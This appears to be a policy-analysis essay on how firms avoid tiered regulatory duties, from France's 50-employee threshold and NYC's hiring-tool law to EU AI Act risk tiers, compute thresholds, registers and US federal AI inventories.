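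Avoidance also depends on how suddenly the cost begins. If the same 100 were spread evenly over the first 50 units above T, each unit would cost 2, and only companies within one unit of the threshold would stay there. Gerster and Lamp (2024), in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, found this pattern among German factories. Those exempt from an electricity tax used more electricity, and the effect was larger when crossing the threshold also brought savings on electricity they would have used anyway. Legislators would struggle to phase in the cost of a technical file this gradually, because most of it is fixed.

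### What economists conclude about exemptions

The usual argument for exempting small firms is that compliance costs them more per unit of output. William Brock and David Evans published an early analysis of tiered regulation in 1985. As Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, they modelled regulations as taxes on output and assumed that the government knew each firm's type, but regulators rarely have that information.

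In Kaplow's model, the government can observe how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is. Regulation reduces the harm from each unit of output but does not eliminate it. The most efficient firms produce well above the output threshold and comply, less efficient firms cluster exactly at the threshold, and the least efficient stay below it and are unaffected.

Kaplow finds that clustering just below an exemption threshold can be good or bad for society. Suppose a regulated firm makes 150 units that each cause €1 of harm, then cuts output to 100 units to become exempt. If each exempt unit causes €1.20 of harm, total harm falls from €150 to €120. If each causes €2, it rises to €200. A firm that is only just willing to shrink gains nothing from doing so, so the net effect on society is the change in harm. The incentive to shrink can therefore be too weak or too strong. Kaplow also finds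 that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption, and that in some cases it is best to have no exemption.

The favourable case depends on firms producing less. A provider that leaves the high-risk tier by rewording its sales material still sells the same product to the same customers. Society saves the cost of compliance but output does not fall, so this avoidance is a loss whenever the duty was worth its cost.

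### French firms at 50 employees

French labour law has the most studied threshold of this kind. In the years the main studies cover, a company with 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50, according to Hot Air's *Why France has so many 49-employee companies* (2012).

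Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the duties cost. They inferred the cost from the bulge of firms just below 50 employees and the lower-than-expected number of firms at every size above it. By their estimates, the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the burden.

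Those figures are reliable only if firms that report 49 employees on their tax forms really have 49. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated each firm's headcount from its workers' social security records and found that the peak at 49 disappeared.

Many firms reported the wrong number even far from the threshold, perhaps through carelessness. But the share declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Under-reporting by exactly one employee rose sharply among firms that had 50, as did under-reporting by exactly two among firms that had 51, so both groups declared 49. Some firms declared 49 even though they had over 20 more employees than that.

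Declaring a false size carried little risk because the tax office did not check the number and generally did not use it to calculate tax. It also seems to have let firms avoid the duty to have a works council. That duty legally depended on actual size, but the share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50 and did not jump when actual size did.

Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data and got similar cost estimates, because their method relies more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike just below the threshold. But the ready-made full-time figures they used left out almost a quarter of jobs. The rebuilt headcounts are probably more accurate, which suggests that the threshold changed the headcounts firms reported on the form more than how many people they hired. The economic damage would then be smaller than 3.4%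 of GDP, and the law would protect fewer workers than the official figures implied.

### US companies at $75 million

American securities law has several thresholds based on public float, the market value of a company's shares held by outside investors. Companies with a float of $75 million or more have stricter reporting duties. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains how the economists Ewens, Xiao and Xu estimated the cost of such duties from the bunching of companies just below the thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They compared the distribution of floats before and after each rule began, then used a model to calculate how large the regulatory cost must have been for companies to distort their finances to avoid it.

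Columbia Business School reports that the later version of the research estimates compliance costs at 1.2% to 1.8% of a company's market value near certain thresholds. The school also reports that these costs are not the main reason the number of US public companies has halved since the 1990s.

The bunching was modest. Researchers detected none at $75 million before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting. Some appeared from 2003, but it virtually disappeared after 2009.

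A small spike at T can mean either that the duties cost little or that staying at T is difficult. In the model above, companies stay at T from 10 units away whether K is 100 and b is 2 or K is 1,000 and b is 20, so bunching shows only the ratio of K to b. A company cannot easily hold its float at $74 million because its share price moves every day, so b may be high. An AI developer can plan a training run much more precisely, and would probably bunch more for the same K.

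Avoiding the higher tier may also worsen the disclosures that firms still make. Kaplow cites Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, who found that firms stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting, and Holder, Karim and Robin, who found that such firms produced worse reports than firms just above the threshold.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the closest thing to a field test of how firms avoid stricter AI obligations. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

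The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the output 34% of the weight and two other criteria 33% each is covered, but one that weights all three equally is not. Two employers can therefore use identical software and owe different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

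*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The 18 audits found among the 391 employers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden the page, or done the audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. If the law covered 10% of the employers, nearly half of those covered complied, but if it covered 60%, only about 8% did. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that breaks the law.

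Nearly all the published audits also reported an impact ratio above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected the less favoured group more than 80% as often as the most favoured one. US regulators treat a lower ratio as a warning sign of discrimination. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers attributed these results to employers being more likely to post favourable audits. An unfavourable audit could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer may consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish one. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

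Some employers gave up more to stay outside the law's scope. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that they avoided AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

The state comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

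Job applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, so a complaint-based system would have worked badly even with a better hotline. The comptroller's figures are stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the students' count, because the auditors could compare two reviews of the same documents. Neither source shows how many employers misjudged or misrepresented whether the law covered them.

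### Five routes out of the higher AI tiers

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe firms avoiding them. The duties on models began earlier, but the figures that would reveal avoidance are mostly secret. The five routes below are therefore largely predictions, some better supported than others by evidence from other laws.

Providers could try to avoid the higher tier by restating a product's intended purpose. The 40-person firm with the CV-ranking tool could rename it a "skills analytics" product, remove recruitment from its brochures, and expect recruiters to find it anyway. The European Union's Omnibus gives providers a similar opportunity with regulated products, because its recitals tie a component's safety function to the purpose "as determined by the provider". A manufacturer might therefore present a collision sensor as a feature for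 smoother movement, although the Act's separate test for dangerous failures could still apply. This route is only a prediction under the AI Act, but something close to it has happened in New York, where some employers claim that their tools do not meet the law's definition, as PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports.

**Splitting a system.** The firm could sell one program that extracts skills from CVs and another that sorts any table by any column. The first might pass as preparatory work and the second as an ordinary office tool, but a recruiter who connects them has a ranking system. This too is a prediction for AI. The corporate version is familiar in France, where Hot Air quotes Thierry Breton, a former minister, on entrepreneurs who start new companies so that none grows past 49 employees. (Breton was later the EU commissioner responsible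 for the AI Act.)

A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) by accepting that its system has a listed use but arguing that it meets one of the four conditions for leaving the higher tier, such as performing a narrow procedural task. Many such claims will be correct. Excessive claims are only a prediction so far, and they will be hard to measure because a wrong claim may be an honest mistake.

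A developer can keep its counted compute below 10^25 operations by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, or by spending more compute when the model runs instead of during training. Developers use both techniques, but they have good commercial reasons to, since small models are cheaper to run. There is no public evidence that a developer has chosen them to avoid a threshold.

Even heavy bunching below 10^25 operations could go unnoticed. If several models were trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations, outside estimates with a 30% error would scatter them between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. Garicano and colleagues show with simulated data that large enough measurement errors make a spike almost impossible to see.

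A company can avoid the higher tier by failing to notify the regulator or by giving it a wrong figure. Askenazy and colleagues observed this in France. It very probably happened in New York too, but researchers could not prove it for any particular employer. Under the EU's rules for AI models, it is still only a prediction. It would be risky for a famous developer, whose large training runs attract attention, but a less well-known company would be more likely to escape notice.

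### A public register without the reasons

The most immediate check on self-classification is public registration. Providers that use an Article 6(3) exemption must still register the system in the EU database, because legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to end this requirement. In the Omnibus recitals, the European Union calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

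The Omnibus did, however, shorten the entry by deleting points 7 and 9 of section B of Annex VIII, which removes the short summary of the provider's grounds for considering its system exempt. The provider must still write a full assessment before selling the system. National authorities can ask to see that assessment, but a journalist or a rejected job applicant cannot.

Dropping the summary was a poor way to save money, since the Commission had estimated the cost of an entire entry at only €100 and the provider has to work out its reasons anyway. Without the summary, outsiders can see that a firm claims its hiring software performs a narrow task, but not why the firm thinks so. Authorities also lose a quick way to choose which assessments to request.

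Registration has a larger gap, which the summary would not have filled. A provider has to register an exemption only if it accepts that its system has a listed use. A provider that says its "skills analytics" product has nothing to do with recruitment doesn't have to register anything. The register will therefore show exemption claims much better than restated purposes, which gives a firm that wants to avoid attention some reason to restate its system's purpose instead of claiming an exemption.

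### When a disclaimer is not enough

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a provider cannot avoid the higher tier merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples, presentation or market positioning promote them. The exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents.

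The draft also covers providers that keep a system's purpose vague. If a provider presents a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission will treat the high-risk uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. An assistant advertised for "all your office work" could therefore be classified as a high-risk recruitment system.

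This rule is sensible because an inspector can enforce it easily by comparing a firm's terms with its website. It works less well against a provider that excludes recruitment in all its written material while its sales staff recommend that use on the phone. Even a sincere and consistent exclusion can fail because customers ignore it. The Act treats such use as misuse, even if it was foreseeable, and the provider's duties then pass to the employer that gave the system its new purpose.

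### Anti-avoidance clauses and designation

An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator disregard an arrangement a company set up to escape a duty. The AI Act has one for exemptions. Under Article 80, an authority that doubts a provider's claim that its system is exempt under Article 6(3) can evaluate the system, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to circumvent the high-risk requirements. California has a simpler clause that adds affiliates' revenue together, so that a developer cannot get under the $500 million threshold by splitting into smaller companies.

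California's clause is easier to apply because it needs no proof of intent. A regulator can add up revenues from company accounts, but it will seldom find written proof that a firm split a product to avoid the AI Act. The firm can usually offer another explanation, such as customers wanting to buy the modules separately. The EU could borrow California's approach by treating modules as a single system when one provider sells them to the same customer for the same task.

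The EU can designate models below its compute threshold, so staying below it does not guarantee that a company avoids the higher tier. The regulator also does not have to show why the company stayed below. In the model above, suppose a regulator designates a share q of the companies that stay at T, and that these companies bear the duties as well as the lost profit. The expected saving from staying falls from K to (1 − q)K. With K = 100 and b = 2, the range of companies that stay shrinks from 10 units to about 7 if q is 50%, and to 5 if q is 75%. A regulator therefore has to designate companies quite often to change their behaviour much, and each designation takes staff and evidence. Designation is probably better for catching a few dangerous models than for discouraging avoidance in general.

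### Loopholes in the compute count

Legislators could close the distillation gap by adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. In the earlier example, this would raise the small model's count from 9 × 10^24 to about 5 × 10^26 operations, far above the EU's threshold. But it would also put a university's tiny model over the threshold if it were trained on a few thousand of the same larger model's answers.

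New York's abandoned $5 million test for distilled models would have spared the university, but it created a second threshold for companies to stay under. A rule could instead count a proportional share of the teacher's compute. If the teacher produces 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime and the small model learns from one trillion of them, 1% of the teacher's compute would count. That adds 5 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25, just over the threshold. But nobody knows the lifetime total when the small model is trained, so its developer could overestimate it to stay under the threshold.

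None of these formulas covers a model that becomes more capable by using extra compute when it runs. For such models, testing what the model can do, combined with the power to designate it for the higher tier, is a better remedy than counting more types of operations.

### Checking what companies declare

All of these measures depend on someone checking. A provider that deliberately misclassifies its product saves the compliance cost K, but if an authority catches it, it pays a fine F and has to comply after all. Misclassifying costs less on average than complying as long as the chance of getting caught is below K/(K + F).

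Suppose a small firm with a turnover of €4 million would have to spend €177,000 on its first quality management system, and the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €120,000. Lying would pay unless the chance of detection was about 60%. For a large company with a compliance cost of €400,000 and a maximum fine of €15 million, a chance of about 3% is enough to deter lying. The small firm's threshold is actually below 60% because it also risks losing the right to sell its product. Still, random spot checks will deter large companies much more easily than small ones.

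The New York audit suggests that the quality of checks matters as much as their number. City staff reviewed company documents but did not use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. According to DLA Piper, the agency agreed after the audit to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Unlike a published summary, a demonstration can show whether recruiters follow the ranking in practice.

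French regulators could have found the false headcounts by comparing them with social security records, which firms have good reason to get right. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* recommends more direct monitoring for this reason. AI regulators could also use records that companies keep for other purposes. Cloud invoices and chip purchases can reveal that a compute figure is implausible, and a sales contract or a customer's job advertisement can reveal a hiring tool sold as something else.

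In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter asking for stronger oversight of the most advanced models. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

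The request is reasonable because the AI Office already has the legal power to demand documents and evaluate models, but needs people who can tell whether the answers are right. Verification would catch a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations after using 2 × 10^25, but not one that really used 9 × 10^24 and distilled the rest of its model's ability from a larger model. The letter is also about model providers, while most unchecked declarations will probably come from firms that classify their own hiring, credit and education software.

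### Uniform duties are evaded too

Companies can avoid uniform disclosure duties too, although supporters can point out that these duties leave no higher tier to avoid. Local Law 144 has no risk tiers and requires the same audit and notice for every covered tool, but employers avoid it by deciding that theirs is not covered.

Every law on AI has at least one boundary that firms can try to stay outside, because it has to define AI. A provider can argue that its program follows fixed rules and infers nothing, or replace a learned model with a scoring formula that its staff wrote by hand. The formula may treat applicants no better than the model did, but the provider would avoid both uniform and risk-scaled duties.

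A company can also technically comply while disclosing very little, as many medical device makers do in their American summaries. It can reuse the same text for every product, such as a training-data summary that mentions "publicly available sources" or a notice that "some services may use AI". Boilerplate is a problem in higher tiers too, but regulators can read the technical files there more carefully because there are far fewer of them than there are notices.

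Uniform duties have an advantage when they are cheap, but it comes from the low cost rather than the uniformity. If a notice costs €330 and a technical file €30,000, the formula for staying at T implies that companies about nine and a half times as far from T would have reason to stay there to avoid the file. If a law required the full file for every AI system, providers would face the €30,000 cost as soon as their software met the definition of AI. They would then have the same reason to dispute whether it learns as they now have to dispute whether it ranks people.

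## Combining a common minimum with added duties

A common minimum is a short disclosure duty that covers every system, with heavier duties added for some. The main reason for it is that a regulator that suspects providers of placing systems in too low a tier has to search the lower tier, and a purely risk-scaled law requires very little disclosure there.

### The circularity argument

Placing a system in a risk tier requires facts about it, such as what it does and whom it affects, and mostly only the provider and the deployer have them. But a risk-scaled law requires detailed disclosure only from providers whose systems are already in the higher tier. If a dangerous system is placed in the lower tier, the law doesn't require the disclosure that would expose the mistake. On this argument, some disclosure duty has to cover every system.

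The information needed to decide which AI systems should face added duties depends on the criterion. Training compute is one number, and a brochure reveals a good deal about intended purpose, but actual risk is much harder to determine. *Bounding the Black Box* points out that AI rules in the EU, China and the United States all assume that someone can assess a system's risk before deployment. It cites tests in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in prompt formatting. This supports the premise that systems are hard to sort by risk, but it weakens the case for a common minimum as the remedy. If experts can't reliably measure a model's risk even when they can test it, a short form won't reveal that risk either. A common minimum can expose a hiring tool that its provider sells as something else,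 but probably not a hidden flaw in a chatbot.

The premise that outsiders lack the facts is debatable because regulators have other ways to learn about a system. Complaints are the cheapest, but they failed in New York partly because rejected applicants did not know that software had judged them. A notice would tell them, but requiring one would itself be a general duty. Incident reports work when harm leaves a trace, as a missed stroke does, but an unfair rejection usually leaves none. The EU also requires AI incident reports only from providers of high-risk systems, so a provider whose system is wrongly placed in a lower tier does not have to report.

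Researchers can test a public chatbot or image generator without its provider's help. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes statistical methods that don't need access to a model's internals, but testers still have to send the system inputs and see its outputs. They can't do that with a tool used inside an employer's hiring department unless the law gives them access.

Audits are the best alternative. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that EU data protection law lets authorities order an organisation to hand over any information they need for their work. This power covers AI systems in every risk tier if they process personal data, so nobody has to write a report in advance. But the authority must know whom to ask, and it needs a list of systems to draw a random sample.

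The alternatives therefore remove most of the case for requiring detailed disclosure from everyone, but there is still a good case for a list of which systems exist, who is responsible for them and what they are for.

### What misclassification does to the comparison

In the invented country with 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them high-risk, tiering costs €6 million when every provider chooses the right tier. If the providers of 20 high-risk systems wrongly choose the lower tier, classification still costs €1 million and notices €2 million, but only 80 providers write a €30,000 file, so the total falls to €5.4 million. Full files for all 1,000 systems would cost €30 million.

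The difference is €24.6 million, or €1.23 million for each of the 20 missed systems. Tiering is the worse choice only if full disclosure would have prevented, on average, more than €1.23 million of harm per missed system.

With M missed systems and a file that costs F, the break-even harm per missed system is:

(F × (900 + M) − €3 million) ÷ M

| Cost of a full file | 5 missed | 20 missed | 50 missed |
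|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €1.21 million | €310,000 | €130,000 |
| €30,000 | €4.83 million | €1.23 million | €510,000 |
| €100,000 | €17.5 million | €4.45 million | €1.84 million |

Requiring full files from every provider looks best when files are cheap and systems are often placed in the wrong tier. If a file costs less than about €3,260 and providers of 20 systems choose the wrong tier, requiring a file from everyone costs less than tiering, even before counting any harm.

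The model assumes that a file averts harm simply by existing. If only one file in ten leads anyone to prevent the harm, the harm at stake in each missed system has to be €12.3 million for full disclosure to break even. The regulator's limited reading time further weakens the case for full disclosure. A regulator with staff to review 100 files can read all 80 that tiering produces. If it receives 1,000 and picks 100 at random, it will read only about ten on high-risk systems. It could therefore know less about dangerous systems under full disclosure, even though full disclosure costs filers far more. It could choose which files to read first, but that would again require sorting systems by risk.

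The model also leaves out harmless systems wrongly placed in the higher tier. If 50 providers write a full file unnecessarily, tiering costs another €1.5 million and the break-even harm falls to about €1.16 million. The model also treats all missed systems alike. Honest mistakes probably cluster among borderline systems, which may do less damage than a typical high-risk system, while a provider that deliberately misclassifies its product may be hiding a much more harmful one.

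The biggest omission is a third option, in which the regulator audits part of the lower tier. Suppose that each audit requires the provider to compile a €30,000 file. Auditing 92 of the 920 lower-tier systems at random would then cost €2.76 million and find two of the missed systems on average, at €1.38 million each. Now suppose that every provider also files a short entry costing €100, the Commission's figure for registration, and that the regulator uses the entries to choose 92 systems that include ten of the missed ones. The extra cost would be €2.86 million, or €286,000 for each system found. Even if the entries raised the number found only from two to three, the cost per system would fall to about €950,000.

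These figures exclude the regulator's time. The case for a common minimum depends most on how well short entries guide audits, which nobody has measured.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest combination requires a brief disclosure from everyone and full documentation from some. The EU's function-triggered notices and high-risk duties roughly follow this pattern, as do the two tiers of frontier developer in California and New York. But the EU's notices do little about circularity, because a minimum duty meant to expose classification errors has to inform someone who can correct them. A chatbot notice informs customers that they are talking to a machine, but the regulator may never learn that the chatbot exists.

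A law could also divide the file into parts with separate triggers. Suppose the €30,000 file has six parts costing €5,000 each. A provider would have to describe its training data if the system uses personal data, report error rates by group if the system scores people, and so on. A provider that wrongly decides one trigger doesn't apply would then omit one part instead of the whole file.

Smaller steps also reduce the incentive to stay below a threshold. In the earlier model, with a cost of K = 100 and a curvature of b = 2, companies stayed below the threshold if their preferred size was up to 10 units above it. If that cost is split equally across six thresholds, each threshold holds back only companies whose preferred size is up to about four units above it. More companies hold back in total, but their combined lost profit falls by about 60% because each gives up much less. This assumes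 that preferred sizes are evenly spread and that the thresholds are far apart.

The drawback is that every provider has to apply six tests. If each additional test costs €200, the five extra ones cost 1,000 providers €1 million, which doubles the original cost of classification. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the same documents from every provider and varying how often an authority checks them. The authority could audit 2% of the lowest-risk systems, 10% of those in between and all of the riskiest. It can also adjust audit rates in smaller steps than lawmakers can adjust documentation duties.

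Some duties can apply only after something observable happens, such as a serious incident or the arrival of many users, so nobody has to predict the system's risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems for adverse events because even perfectly designed safety policies won't prevent every serious harm. It adds that existing regulators could often act on such reports without new AI-specific powers. It also mentions the number of users as a possible threshold.

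The 40-person firm with the CV-ranking tool shows how a user threshold might work. Suppose a firm owes a full file once its tool has assessed 100,000 people in a year. If each employer screens 5,000 applicants, the firm owes the file after its twentieth customer, when it has revenue to pay for the work. But the firm would need usage figures from its customers, and the first 99,999 applicants would have less protection than the rest.

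An incident trigger adds duties only after somebody has been hurt, and it gives a company a reason not to look too closely for incidents. It suits visible, limited harms, but waiting for a first incident would be far too late for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

A change of purpose can also trigger a duty. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a bank that turns a fraud detection system into one that assesses credit risk. The original developer then generally has to tell the bank about the system's capabilities, limits and risks. Each move of a system to a lower tier could also require the provider to give a written reason.

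The amount of detail can vary by reader, with the public receiving a short entry and the regulator holding the full file. EU laws support this arrangement by binding regulators to confidentiality. Data protection officials must keep what they learn secret even after leaving their jobs, and authorities enforcing the AI Act must protect trade secrets and security interests. The arrangement still requires the public to trust the regulator to read the file.

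### The inventories of US federal agencies

The closest test of a common minimum is the annual inventory US government agencies must make of their own AI uses. An executive order introduced the requirement in 2020, and Congress later made it law. Each entry describes one "use case", an application of AI for a particular purpose.

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out how agencies report their AI uses. It lets them report 20 common uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents. Other uses need individual entries with up to 23 fields, covering the problem the AI should solve and its outputs, vendor and data. For deployed "high-impact" uses, agencies must complete nine more fields on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

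A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around these uses or stop them.

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which 445, or 12.3%, are high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase in listed uses since 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive calculates 105% from a lower 2024 total. Part of the growth came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because it began to include research projects, without any major change in how it used AI, according to a spokeswoman cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government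 AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

The inventory omits the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Defense Department, gives a count of 378 uses.

### Missing entries and changing labels

The common minimum has worked worst in some of the places where it is most important. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate audit of the federal tax agency, the IRS, found at least one quality problem in 62 entries in the agency's internal inventory, which had 126 active uses in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries stated no expected benefit.

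The inventory also left out tools that IRS criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases, and AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials had not known that ID.me's service involved AI. Some staff thought the rules did not cover contracted tools, and the investigators worried about revealing their methods. The IRS had also not checked all of its existing contracts for AI. These gaps are more serious than the omission of a low-risk tool, because OMB presumes that several kinds of law enforcement use are high-impact.

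Other agencies published no inventory for years. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024 and that its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses.

The labels are inconsistent too. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag uses that controlled or "significantly influenced" outcomes, and they flagged 16.5% of the 2024 inventory. The Trump administration narrowed the test to a "principal basis" for decisions. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that agencies kept 175 flagged uses in the higher category, downgraded 32 and upgraded eight others. The downgrades included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than half of the downgrades rested on the new wording, so they show how much the definition matters but don't establish an error rate.

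In another 110 cases, agencies presumed a use was high-impact and then decided it wasn't. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is hard to apply because AI usually informs a human decision. Asking whether the AI is part of the decision at all would be easier.

Some agencies reclassified AI uses around the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Energy Department relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, so it no longer had to apply the safeguards to them. The new label may well have been correct for an office assistant. Veterans Affairs moved four uses out of deployment, which also exempted them, but completed the nine extra fields for its other 90 deployed high-impact uses. According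 to Brookings, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the government's 2025 inventory lacked some required information.

Homeland Security's July update to its AI inventory is the closest example of the circularity problem. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status and deleted the reader's safeguard fields. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that when the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner".

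OMB could fix this with little extra work by requiring the nine fields for every deployed use that an agency first presumed to be high-impact, even if the agency later decided it was not. That would add at most 110 uses to the current 445. Outsiders could then check each downgrade against the evidence, and agencies would gain less by downgrading.

The inventories are only a rough guide to what companies would do, because agencies have no competitors and pay no fines for a bad entry, though they share a company's reason to prefer the lighter label. Still, the common list made the relabelling visible. Journalists and researchers could compare the January and July versions only because a downgraded use normally stays on the list.

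### The UK's algorithm register

Britain has a smaller register of algorithms in the public sector. The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme, and later made it mandatory for central government departments and for public bodies that deal directly with the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* divides each record by audience rather than by the tool's risk, with a short account for general readers and a more technical one for specialists.

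Uptake has been slow. The Open Government Partnership, an international body, counted 59 systems on the register when it reviewed the scheme, and observed that a mandate alone does not produce immediate action. By spring 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article also reports that the government met its goal of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools it had identified in its departments by March 2025.

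In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026), so nobody can calculate what share of those tools the 125 records cover. The 125 records are also not comparable with America's 3,611, because the American list includes research projects and tools still in development.

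The British enforcement method is better than it looks from the numbers. The standard is government policy, not law, but a team seeking money for a tool the standard covers must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This catches new purchases while officials have the vendor's attention, and the same method could have revealed the ID.me software at the IRS. It does less for tools that departments already own or get free.

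### Objections to a common minimum

A common minimum tends to grow because people propose another field after each scandal, no single field is much of a burden, and nobody has to defend the total. The American form already has 23 fields before an agency reaches the nine on risk. But the US health department recently abolished its list of 31 facts about predictive tools, and the EU shortened its entry for exempted systems.

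Legislators can limit growth by setting a maximum cost per entry. In the invented country, if entries help the regulator find three missed systems instead of two, they are worth at most €1,380 each. If they cost more than that, the regulator would do better to spend the money on more random audits instead. OMB's collective reporting is another sensible limit, since offices that transcribe their meetings don't each need a separate entry.

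Critics also object that thin entries go unread. Most citizens will never open a spreadsheet of federal AI uses, but a register, unlike a deepfake label, doesn't depend on the general public reading it. Reporters and policy analysts found the deleted fields at Homeland Security. OMB requires agencies to publish their lists in a machine-readable format, so a regulator can search them for a word such as "recruitment" in seconds.

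How much detail an entry needs depends on how it will be used. IRS officials told GAO they would rather receive a name, a contact and a business unit than nothing, because they would at least know the AI existed. That is enough for random audits, but to choose which systems to audit, a regulator also needs to know what each system does and whom it affects. An entry that combines several uses can obscure that information. GAO thought the IRS should have split two such entries, partly so that it could weigh the risks of each use separately.

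Two layers cost more than one. In the example, the entries add €100,000 to the €5.4 million cost of tiering, or less than 2%. The combination costs far more than requiring only a basic notice from everyone, but nearly all of the difference comes from classification and full files. Someone who thinks those files are worth having should not object much to adding the entries.

A real economy has many more than 1,000 AI systems, and registering every spam filter would make little sense even at €100 each. A narrower list could cover systems sold for use in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit or policing, whether or not their providers consider them high-risk. That list would also cover the "skills analytics" firm that now avoids registration by denying that its product has a listed use.

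Governments easily forget the upkeep that inventories require. The IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 because it had lost staff, and by May it was accepting incomplete entries.
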